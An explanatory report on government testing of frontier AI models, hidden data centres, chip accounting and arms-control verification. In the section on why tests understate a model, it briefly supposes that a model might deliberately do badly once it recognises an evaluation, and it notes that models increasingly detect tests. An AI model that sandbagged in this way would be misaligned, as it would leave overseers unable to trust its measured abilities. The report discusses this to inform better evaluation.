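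CAISI's independence has weakened. It has had no permanent head since a director resigned after a few months, and by August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to two White House officials. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked the companies to withhold their models from Britain. ABC News reports that critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money.

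### Why a government might keep test results to itself

The White House's stated reason for getting access first makes sense but is incomplete. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in government systems too, and whoever has it first can repair their own systems first. They can also use the flaws to attack other people's systems. The NSA does both, so early access is valuable to it for defense and attack.

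Test results also indicate who is ahead. A government that knows how strong the best unreleased model is can plan its diplomacy, export controls and military spending accordingly, while other governments have to guess. It can also use access to the model to bargain. Each additional tester increases the risk that a spy will steal the model, particularly if the tester has a version without safeguards.

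But these reasons justify withholding the model more than they justify withholding its score. If the US told Britain that an unreleased model had completed 60% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, Britain would learn that it should start preparing, without learning of any flaw in an American system. The need to repair American systems first can justify waiting a few weeks to share the model, but it is a poor reason to withhold the score. A government that withholds the score as well presumably doesn't want others to know how large its lead is.

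If the results of government testing go only to a few officials, as Kokotajlo expected, the legislature, the public and allied countries will know no more than before.

### Why a test can understate a model

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its full ability through prompts, tools and further training. Testers who give a model poor tools or stop too early will record a lower score than a determined user would get. Apart from staff at rival laboratories, the people best placed to elicit a model's full ability usually work for its developer.

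Even the number of attempts matters a great deal, because an attacker often needs only one success. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Highest success rate that testers can't rule out if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
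| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in four. Outside testers often can't run the thousands of attempts that a developer can run on its own chips.

In July 2026 testers told Axios that they sometimes got days with a new model instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

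Money also limits government testing. A realistic hacking test needs serious flaws that nobody has published, because a model may have read about the published ones. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, a tenth to a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

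Saturated tests, like those METR warned about at Anthropic, can hide a lead entirely. Some public tests also overstate the ability of a model that has seen the questions in training. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older programming problems from one contest site but none of ten recent ones. A company that trained on public tests could look closer to the leader than it was.

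The testers may also have a weaker version of the model than the developer uses. Safeguards can make a model refuse a task it can do. The developer might give its own staff better tools, let the model do more computation on each problem, or continue training it after the test has begun.

Some underperformance might be deliberate. A developer has a motive to hold back a model's score if a high one brings extra duties, as it does under the American framework, where crossing the NSA's threshold leads to a request for up to 30 days' access. Volkswagen, facing a similar temptation, installed software that detected an official emissions test and made its cars run more cleanly during it. A model could also do badly on purpose if it recognised a test and had goals of its own. Chan told Axios that models were increasingly learning to recognise evaluations, which makes it hard to know how they would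 behave outside them.

All these problems except training on the questions lower the score, so a high score is good evidence of a lead, but a low score is weak evidence against one.

A more basic gap is that most government tests take place because a developer is about to release a model. The 30 days in the June order are counted back from the release to trusted partners. The order also lets developers ask the government to assess models still in development, but a company that planned to keep its strongest model for its own research might never ask. METR and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, both think a model can do harm before its release. Outside tests during training would address that risk and have a better chance of catching a lead before it grew.

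### When both sides have something to hide

Better tests need deeper access to models, which developers resist, and testers also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and defines it using sets.

There is a mutual privacy problem if the evaluator needs some information that the model's owner wants to hide, and the owner also needs some information that the evaluator wants to hide.

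| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, design, training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that the testers stay within agreed limits and protect what they see |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and scoring | The exact version of the model, a version without safeguards, and sometimes a view of its internal workings |

If the developer monitors the testers to make sure they follow the rules, it will probably see the test questions, even though it doesn't strictly need to. It could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would no longer measure much.

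Testers usually send their questions to a model running on the developer's computers. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but testers can't check this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, were worried about leaks, so they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones. The difficulty is greater for the NSA, whose questions are classified. Either the NSA must send secret questions to a company's computers, or the company must send its most valuable model to the government's. The June order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property but does not explain how to provide it.

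Bucknall and colleagues review several remedies. None of the technical ones was close to solving the whole problem in 2025.

| Remedy | How it would work | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral intermediary | A third party sees everything and passes on only what each side needs to know | Needs no new technology, but both sides must trust it and the developer gives up some control |
| Version identifiers | A code identifies the tested model and shows whether customers get the same one | Simple codes seem feasible; cryptographic guarantees would take longer |
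| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptography lets a developer prove that a result is correct without revealing the model | Researchers have proposed methods that protect the model, but these assume that the developer sees the whole test |
| Secure enclaves | A protected part of a chip runs the test, shielding the model and the questions | One early demonstration, which handled only benchmark tests and revealed the model's design to the evaluator |

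They knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a developer was not recording the testers' questions. Version identifiers look like the easiest improvement, because a random code need not reveal anything about the model. They would help catch a developer that submitted one version and sold another, but would not reveal a third version that it kept for itself. The other remedies have the same limit, because they only make it safer to test a model that the developer has agreed to submit.

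Keeping tests from developers also has a drawback. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But to keep evaluators independent, they would rather give them more information and deeper access, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

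Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions and answers secret, to prevent cheating, but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works, so that outsiders can judge it. NIST has long done something similar with face recognition software. In its 2006 test, it ran every company's software on the same hidden images under the same conditions, and it publishes detailed results.

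The American framework for frontier models keeps all of this secret, including the threshold. Under NIST's older approach, the government would publish each developer's score and a description of the test but keep the questions classified. Attackers would learn little they could use, and other governments would know roughly how far ahead the leading model was.

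## Finding an undeclared data centre

A government cannot test a model that another state keeps secret. But the chips that train and run the model take up space, draw electricity and give off heat, and outsiders find many AI data centres without needing permission. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its public map of AI data centres covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

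### What the public map shows

Epoch AI first learns of most sites from news, company announcements, social media and other databases, according to its *Methodology*. Researchers then buy satellite images and look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

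The cooling equipment also indicates how big a site is, because a data centre has to remove roughly as much heat as its computers produce. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates each one's capacity from its fans and dimensions, and calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's IT power, the power that its computing equipment can use, from its cooling capacity, with an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But the method once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers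 had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

Epoch AI's map of data centres began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Data centers* now lists 96 sites. The first 13 sites added more than one percentage point each, while the latest ten added about a fifth of a point each. The contribution per site has fallen partly because the world total keeps growing and partly because the largest sites are the easiest to find.

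Most of the missing 54% is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many data centres under 100 MW could together provide a lot of compute. So a site's absence from the map is no reason to suspect its owner. The map also doesn't reveal who uses the sites it lists, because AI companies rent much of their compute and often keep the arrangements secret.

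The method does work in China, where Epoch AI has less paperwork to draw on. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known site.

### How large a hidden project might be

An H100 and its share of the surrounding server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 148 MW, then 20% to 40% for cooling and power losses. The whole site would need roughly 180 to 210 MW.

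The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, also known as AI 2040, models a much larger hidden project. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centres. Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors call the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. They assume that a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

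This is the lowest of several figures connected with the plan. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the project, quotes its estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, says that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The rest would come to 3 million H100-equivalents. The project's own post says that the team had conflicting intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

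The power such a project needs depends on its chips. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Huawei's chips at Horinger use about 2.1.

| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of 200 million | IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency | IT power at Horinger's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 425 MW | 1,050 MW |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1,280 MW | 3,150 MW |
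| 3 million | 1.5% | 2,550 MW | 6,300 MW |

The AI data centre with the most power on Epoch AI's map has 1,037 MW, so even the smallest project here would be conspicuous today if it occupied one site. It will become less conspicuous as compute per watt rises. Since 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power has doubled every ten, which implies that compute per watt has grown by roughly 43% a year. At that rate, the power figures in the table would halve in about two years.

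### Six layers of verification

A state that has agreed to declare its AI data centres might declare most of them and hide one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for that site from checking what happens at the declared ones. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification and considers uses of AI compute that involve thousands of chips for several months.

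| Layer | What it would observe | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips | Needs development |
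| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Analysts probably need separate computers that both sides trust | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are | Could start fairly soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie well | Could start fairly soon |
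| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted communications and hacked systems | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Governments already do it |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one of the six layers could eventually verify an agreement by itself. But a tap or a power meter only monitors the chips beside it, so these devices help find a hidden site mainly by ruling out known chips. If they show that a state's known chips are all busy with declared work, a secret project has to run on other chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as useful supplements that are less robust than the six layers.

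### Following the chips

Accounting for AI chips may be easier than searching the world for an undeclared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips because only a few companies make them, and because developers are learning to make several data centres work as one. Inspectors would record the chips as they left the factory or count them at declared sites, then check that they stayed at those sites.

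In principle this can reveal a hidden site, since any chips that a state bought but cannot account for must be somewhere. But it requires very good records. An error of more than 0.25% in the world total would be enough to hide a shortfall of 500,000 chips out of 200 million. Checking one country is easier. If the state owned a tenth of the world's compute, the same shortfall would be 2.5% of its stock.

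Public records are much less accurate than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. More than a fifth therefore had no known owner, and identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is. Manufacturers' private sales records would fill many of the gaps, which is presumably why the AI Futures Project expects to reach 98.5%.

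Sales records show a chip's first buyer, but that buyer may resell it. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. American officials were already restricting these exports, yet outside researchers could not estimate the number smuggled to within a factor of ten. According to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, which draws on a Reuters report, US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, and Chinese buyers now look for them.

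A more systematic method would have the chips prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip appear further away than it is, but not closer. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think this would need new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, and better protection for the secret key. The method also can't locate chips that don't take part, such as unregistered ones.

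Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and install cameras so that a state can't move them to a secret site unnoticed. To find chips that were never declared, inspectors need the right to visit other sites. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice, but no country has ever used this right. Even with such a right, inspectors would still need to know where to look.

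### Looking for the building

Electricity demand can suggest where to look. Epoch AI has learned about sites from a grid operator's notices of large new customers, and air-quality permits often list the number and size of a site's backup generators. But other industries also use a lot of power, and a state that wants to conceal a site may not publish such documents.

Suppliers' records can help identify what the power is for. One of the companies behind OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, disclosed the site's power capacity and number of chips in an annual report, and a construction company has described its work on Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI compared six estimates for the Abilene site, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW. Inspectors with access to the suppliers' order books could do this more systematically.

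A satellite image shows the building, and a series of images shows how quickly it is growing. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images, alongside other methods, as an independent check on permits and company statements. They work best when the search area is already small. Some data centres also have little visible cooling equipment, although Epoch AI expects that to become rarer as chips are packed more densely.

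Infrared images can reveal whether a building is in use. The company SatVu has photographed the heat from a 700 MW cryptocurrency mining site in enough detail to distinguish features 3.5 metres across, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Heat shows that a site is running a lot of equipment, but an analyst needs other evidence to conclude that the equipment is used for AI.

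All these methods work much less well on smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is few enough for a government to examine one by one. That estimate leaves out buildings whose owners don't label them as data centres. According to the survey, the search is infeasible below some size because nothing sets a data centre apart, and the same limit probably applies to intercepted signals and ground-based physical measurements.

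### People who know about the site

An undeclared data centre needs people to build, run and use it, and any of them could report it. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research, and ranks whistleblowers first among the eight aimed at covert projects. The ranking is informal, but there are good precedents for whistleblower programmes. One run by an American financial regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For somebody reporting on their own government, asylum for the whole family may matter more than money.

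A hidden project is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. If each has an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 500 people but less than 10% with 50. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier AI research, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if a group of them stopped publishing or changed jobs. Automated AI research could make a hidden project both faster and harder to detect, because fewer people would be needed who might report it or whose absence might be noticed.

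Inspectors would interview researchers and officials who have not come forward. An observer from the researcher's own country might attend, which would discourage mistreatment but probably also honesty. Scher suggests research on lie detection but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Inspectors could still use a doubtful result to decide whom to question next.

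Intelligence agencies can watch for chip rentals, unusual hiring and secret purchases without anyone's agreement. It is less clear whether AI will help them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood it with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where their opponents' officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet.

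Scher suggests that shared evaluation could help in the search for undeclared data centres. If a state's declared models suddenly improve by more than its declared research can explain, testers have a reason to suspect undeclared research. This only works if the state uses discoveries from that research in a model that others can test.

### What several weak methods add up to

Nobody has measured how often these methods would find a hidden AI data centre. Suppose each has a 30% chance of finding a particular site in a given year. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 51% for two methods and 83% for five. If the yearly chance stays the same, two methods have an even chance of finding the site within about twelve months, and five methods within about five months.

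Detection methods are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. In practice, they seldom are. If analysts only examine satellite images of places that an informant has mentioned, both methods will miss any data centre the informant leaves out. A competent security service also makes several methods less effective at once.

Suppose instead that half of all hidden projects are careless and half are well run, and that each method has a 50% chance of finding a careless project in a given year but only a 10% chance of finding a well-run one. The average is still 30%, but five methods now find only 69% of projects in the first year and take two years to find 83%. Most of the projects that remain undetected are well run, and these are also the ones to worry about.

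More methods also mean more false alarms, since each might have, say, a 5% chance per year of pointing to a hidden site that does not exist.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of an alarm if there is a hidden site | Chance of an alarm if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five methods | 83% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 47% | 2% |

If inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance of a hidden site, an alarm under the first rule raises that to only 29%. An alarm under the second rule raises it to 70%, but inspectors using that rule would miss more than half of the real sites each year. It would be sensible for them to use the first rule to decide where to inspect and a stricter standard to decide whether to make an accusation.

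The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. An unnecessary inspection exposes some secrets and damages goodwill. The response under Plan A, which *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* by the research organisation Forethought describes, is much more severe. Each power would place almost all its data centres in a country within the other's reach, and a power that detected a breach would destroy the other's data centres. Forethought therefore lists quick and reliable detection as a challenge for the plan. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, replacing only the 96 sites on Epoch's map would cost about $570 billion.

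### Would a hidden site be large enough to matter?

The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would probably be too small to win. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimates that it would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The team gives it around a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040. Declared projects in the scenario reach that level in the mid-2030s, so a covert project that succeeded might still be behind. According to Alexander, the team calculated that the hidden 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

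The 10% figure is consistent with a fairly low rate of detection. If the project needed the whole eleven years from 2029, a 10% chance of staying hidden throughout would correspond to a yearly detection rate of about 19%, far below the 83% in the example above. The team's confidence comes mainly from the shortage of compute. Chips also wear out, and a hidden project would struggle to replace them if both governments were monitoring the factories. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

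Distributed training might weaken this conclusion, because it would let a project combine many small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of around 5,000 chips. A group that size would draw only about 6.5 MW if the chips were H100s. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. That is good evidence about what is possible now, but weaker evidence about what a state could do under an agreement, because a state hiding a project would have a reason to perfect distributed training that developers who can build one enormous data centre mostly lack.

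Better algorithms are the more serious reason for doubt, because developing them can take very few chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less than eight H100-equivalents. No inspector could find every group of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important only show their full benefit at scale. A hidden project could look for ideas with few chips, but would need its main site to find out which ones worked at scale.

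If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a hidden project with a 30-fold shortage of compute would take about three years to match what the leaders could do when the deal began. It would take about a year and a half if efficiency grows ninefold a year, and about a year if it grows 27-fold. The faster rates are rough inferences from METR's study of Anthropic, which had far more compute for experiments than a hidden project would, but a hidden project could also copy other people's discoveries. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects, which is why Plan A is designed to make progress depend mostly on compute.

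A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* raises the more extreme possibility that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could in principle run more than a million brains' worth of computation, if a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Responding to a similar worry, the AI Futures Project says that sudden discoveries of radically more efficient designs have been rare, and that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. Counting chips cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about an algorithm that nobody has found.

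The danger from a hidden site also depends on whether the declared developers keep advancing. If they advance as fast as they can, a project with 30 times less compute has to be more than 30 times as efficient to overtake one of them. If an agreement holds them at a fixed level, the hidden project only has to pass that level, and it can spend years doing so. Inspectors therefore need to find smaller sites under an agreement to stop advancing than under an agreement to be open.

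A site too small to win the race could still do harm. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law, in about six days. A state that had stolen a leading model's weights could skip training and use the whole site to run copies of the model.

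## What nuclear and biological arms control shows about hidden programmes

Governments were hiding weapons programmes from each other long before AI. Routine inspection uncovered none of the four secrets in this table.

| Episode | The secret | Who did not know | How long it lasted | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The American atomic bomb | The public and most of Congress | About three years, to August 1945 | Spies told the Soviet Union; Hiroshima told everyone else |
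| Missile gap | How few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had | The US government and public | About four years, 1957 to 1961 | Satellite photographs |
| Soviet biological weapons | A large programme that a treaty banned | The treaty's other members | At least 14 years, from 1975 | A defector |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Work towards a bomb | International inspectors | About a decade, to 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War |

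### Four secrets and how they came out

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, but most members of Congress voted money for it without knowing what it was. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, asked about its factories but agreed to drop the matter. He learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. Kokotajlo notes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. Soviet intelligence had known about the work since the early 1940s, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

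The Soviet Union knew about the American lead but could not close it quickly. It first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The bomb closely copied the American design, which Soviet scientists had obtained years before they had the plutonium to build it.

Soviet secrecy led the United States to respond to a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about its missiles, and American intelligence projected that it might have as many as 500 long-range ones by the early 1960s. American spy planes photographed only part of the country, and their flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Satellites began returning photographs that August, and by September 1961 the American estimate was down to 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. By then John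 F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on closing the gap, had already sped up American missile production.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they had no right to inspect the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

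Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material it declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that Iraq ran its secret programme in buildings next to the declared ones. The inspectors' job was to check that nobody had diverted the declared material, and they had little power to look for anything else.

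Experts give several reasons why the treaty's negotiators accepted this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, thought most states could not build a complete secret supply chain, and believed governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked. After Iraq's near success, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to adopt. It lets inspectors visit almost any location in a participating country, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material. Inspectors used these powers at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them.

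The Additional Protocol is much better for investigating a suspicion than for forming one. According to Baker, the IAEA still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. The IAEA can also be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force.

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement (non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans) and found that the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure. But few states have tested these systems by trying to cheat, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record. Baker thinks little cheating has gone undetected, because a state that builds a bomb gains deterrence and prestige by revealing it. A state with a hidden AI lead might gain more by staying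 quiet while it extended the lead.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race, but states still refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains this with the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections that can prove a state is keeping its promises may also show an enemy how to defeat it.

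In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost *k* to try to acquire a new weapon, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it tries and fails, the other state catches it with probability τ. Let *G* be the value of the new weapon to the cheat, compared with being caught and punished. Let *S* be what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating only if

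[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. On the left, *S* is the most the other state can offer for good behaviour, and the bracketed term is the chance that a state loses it by cheating. The table gives examples with *S* = 4 and *k* = 1.

| Chance that cheating succeeds in each period (λ) | Value of the new weapon (*G*) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
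|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 17% |
| 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 10% | 40 | 72% |

Doubling either the speed of cheating or the value of the prize raises the necessary chance of detection about fourfold.

A state can make its cheating easier to detect (raise τ) by admitting inspectors or sharing information, but this may also help the other side in a war. Past some level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. Suppose that level corresponds to a 50% chance of detection. If a 17% chance is enough to deter cheating, any level between 17% and 50% will work. If deterrence requires a 69% chance, no deal is possible.

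The model therefore predicts a deal without inspections if spies and satellites provide enough monitoring by themselves, a deal with inspections if the openness they require is safe, and no deal otherwise. Without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, even if one state could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, neither side would be worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

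### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. That office had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

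The second case is the period between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could monitor such a switch. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed the weakness of its defences, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

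The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could see launchers more reliably.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one production site on each side. The Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one with identical first stages. A scanner at the gate measured the second stage, enough to tell them apart without revealing the permitted missile's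 design.

The same problem arose with biological weapons. Even after learning about the Soviet programme, the United States turned down the chance to set up routine inspections in the 1990s. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, it did so mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

This is good evidence that the trade-off mattered in very different settings, but weaker evidence that it is the main reason arms control is rare. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other obstacles were present too. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be willing to make a deal in principle before monitoring matters. But states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. According to New Books Network,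 Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that another factor, uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, can make agreement possible.

Enforcement is also difficult. In the model, a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a state expects no punishment, better monitoring will not deter it. The IAEA can't punish violators itself. It reports serious cases to the United Nations, and governments decide what to do.

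### Chips as the new uranium

Baker applies the nuclear record to the training of large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Like uranium and plutonium, these chips are scarce, countable and useful for peaceful purposes. A state could declare its stock, and inspectors could check the declaration. This should be easier for chips in one respect, because fewer companies make them than mine or process uranium.

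Uranium enrichment is easier to trace after the fact because it scatters distinctive particles, like those inspectors found at the suspected Iranian sites. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nothing comparable | Advanced chips |
| Physical traces | Radiation and distinctive particles | Few, because vaccine makers use similar equipment | Heat and power use, like any data centre's |
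| Making another copy | Needs more scarce material | Grow more of the microbe | Copy a file |
| Main peaceful use | Electricity | Medicine | Almost any industry |

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe argue that the trade-off is worse when a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, because inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is closely integrated with other activities, because a closer look reveals more secrets. The paper covers modern weapons technology in general, but AI seems to have both features. The chips that train a secret model may also hold customers' data and run ordinary services.

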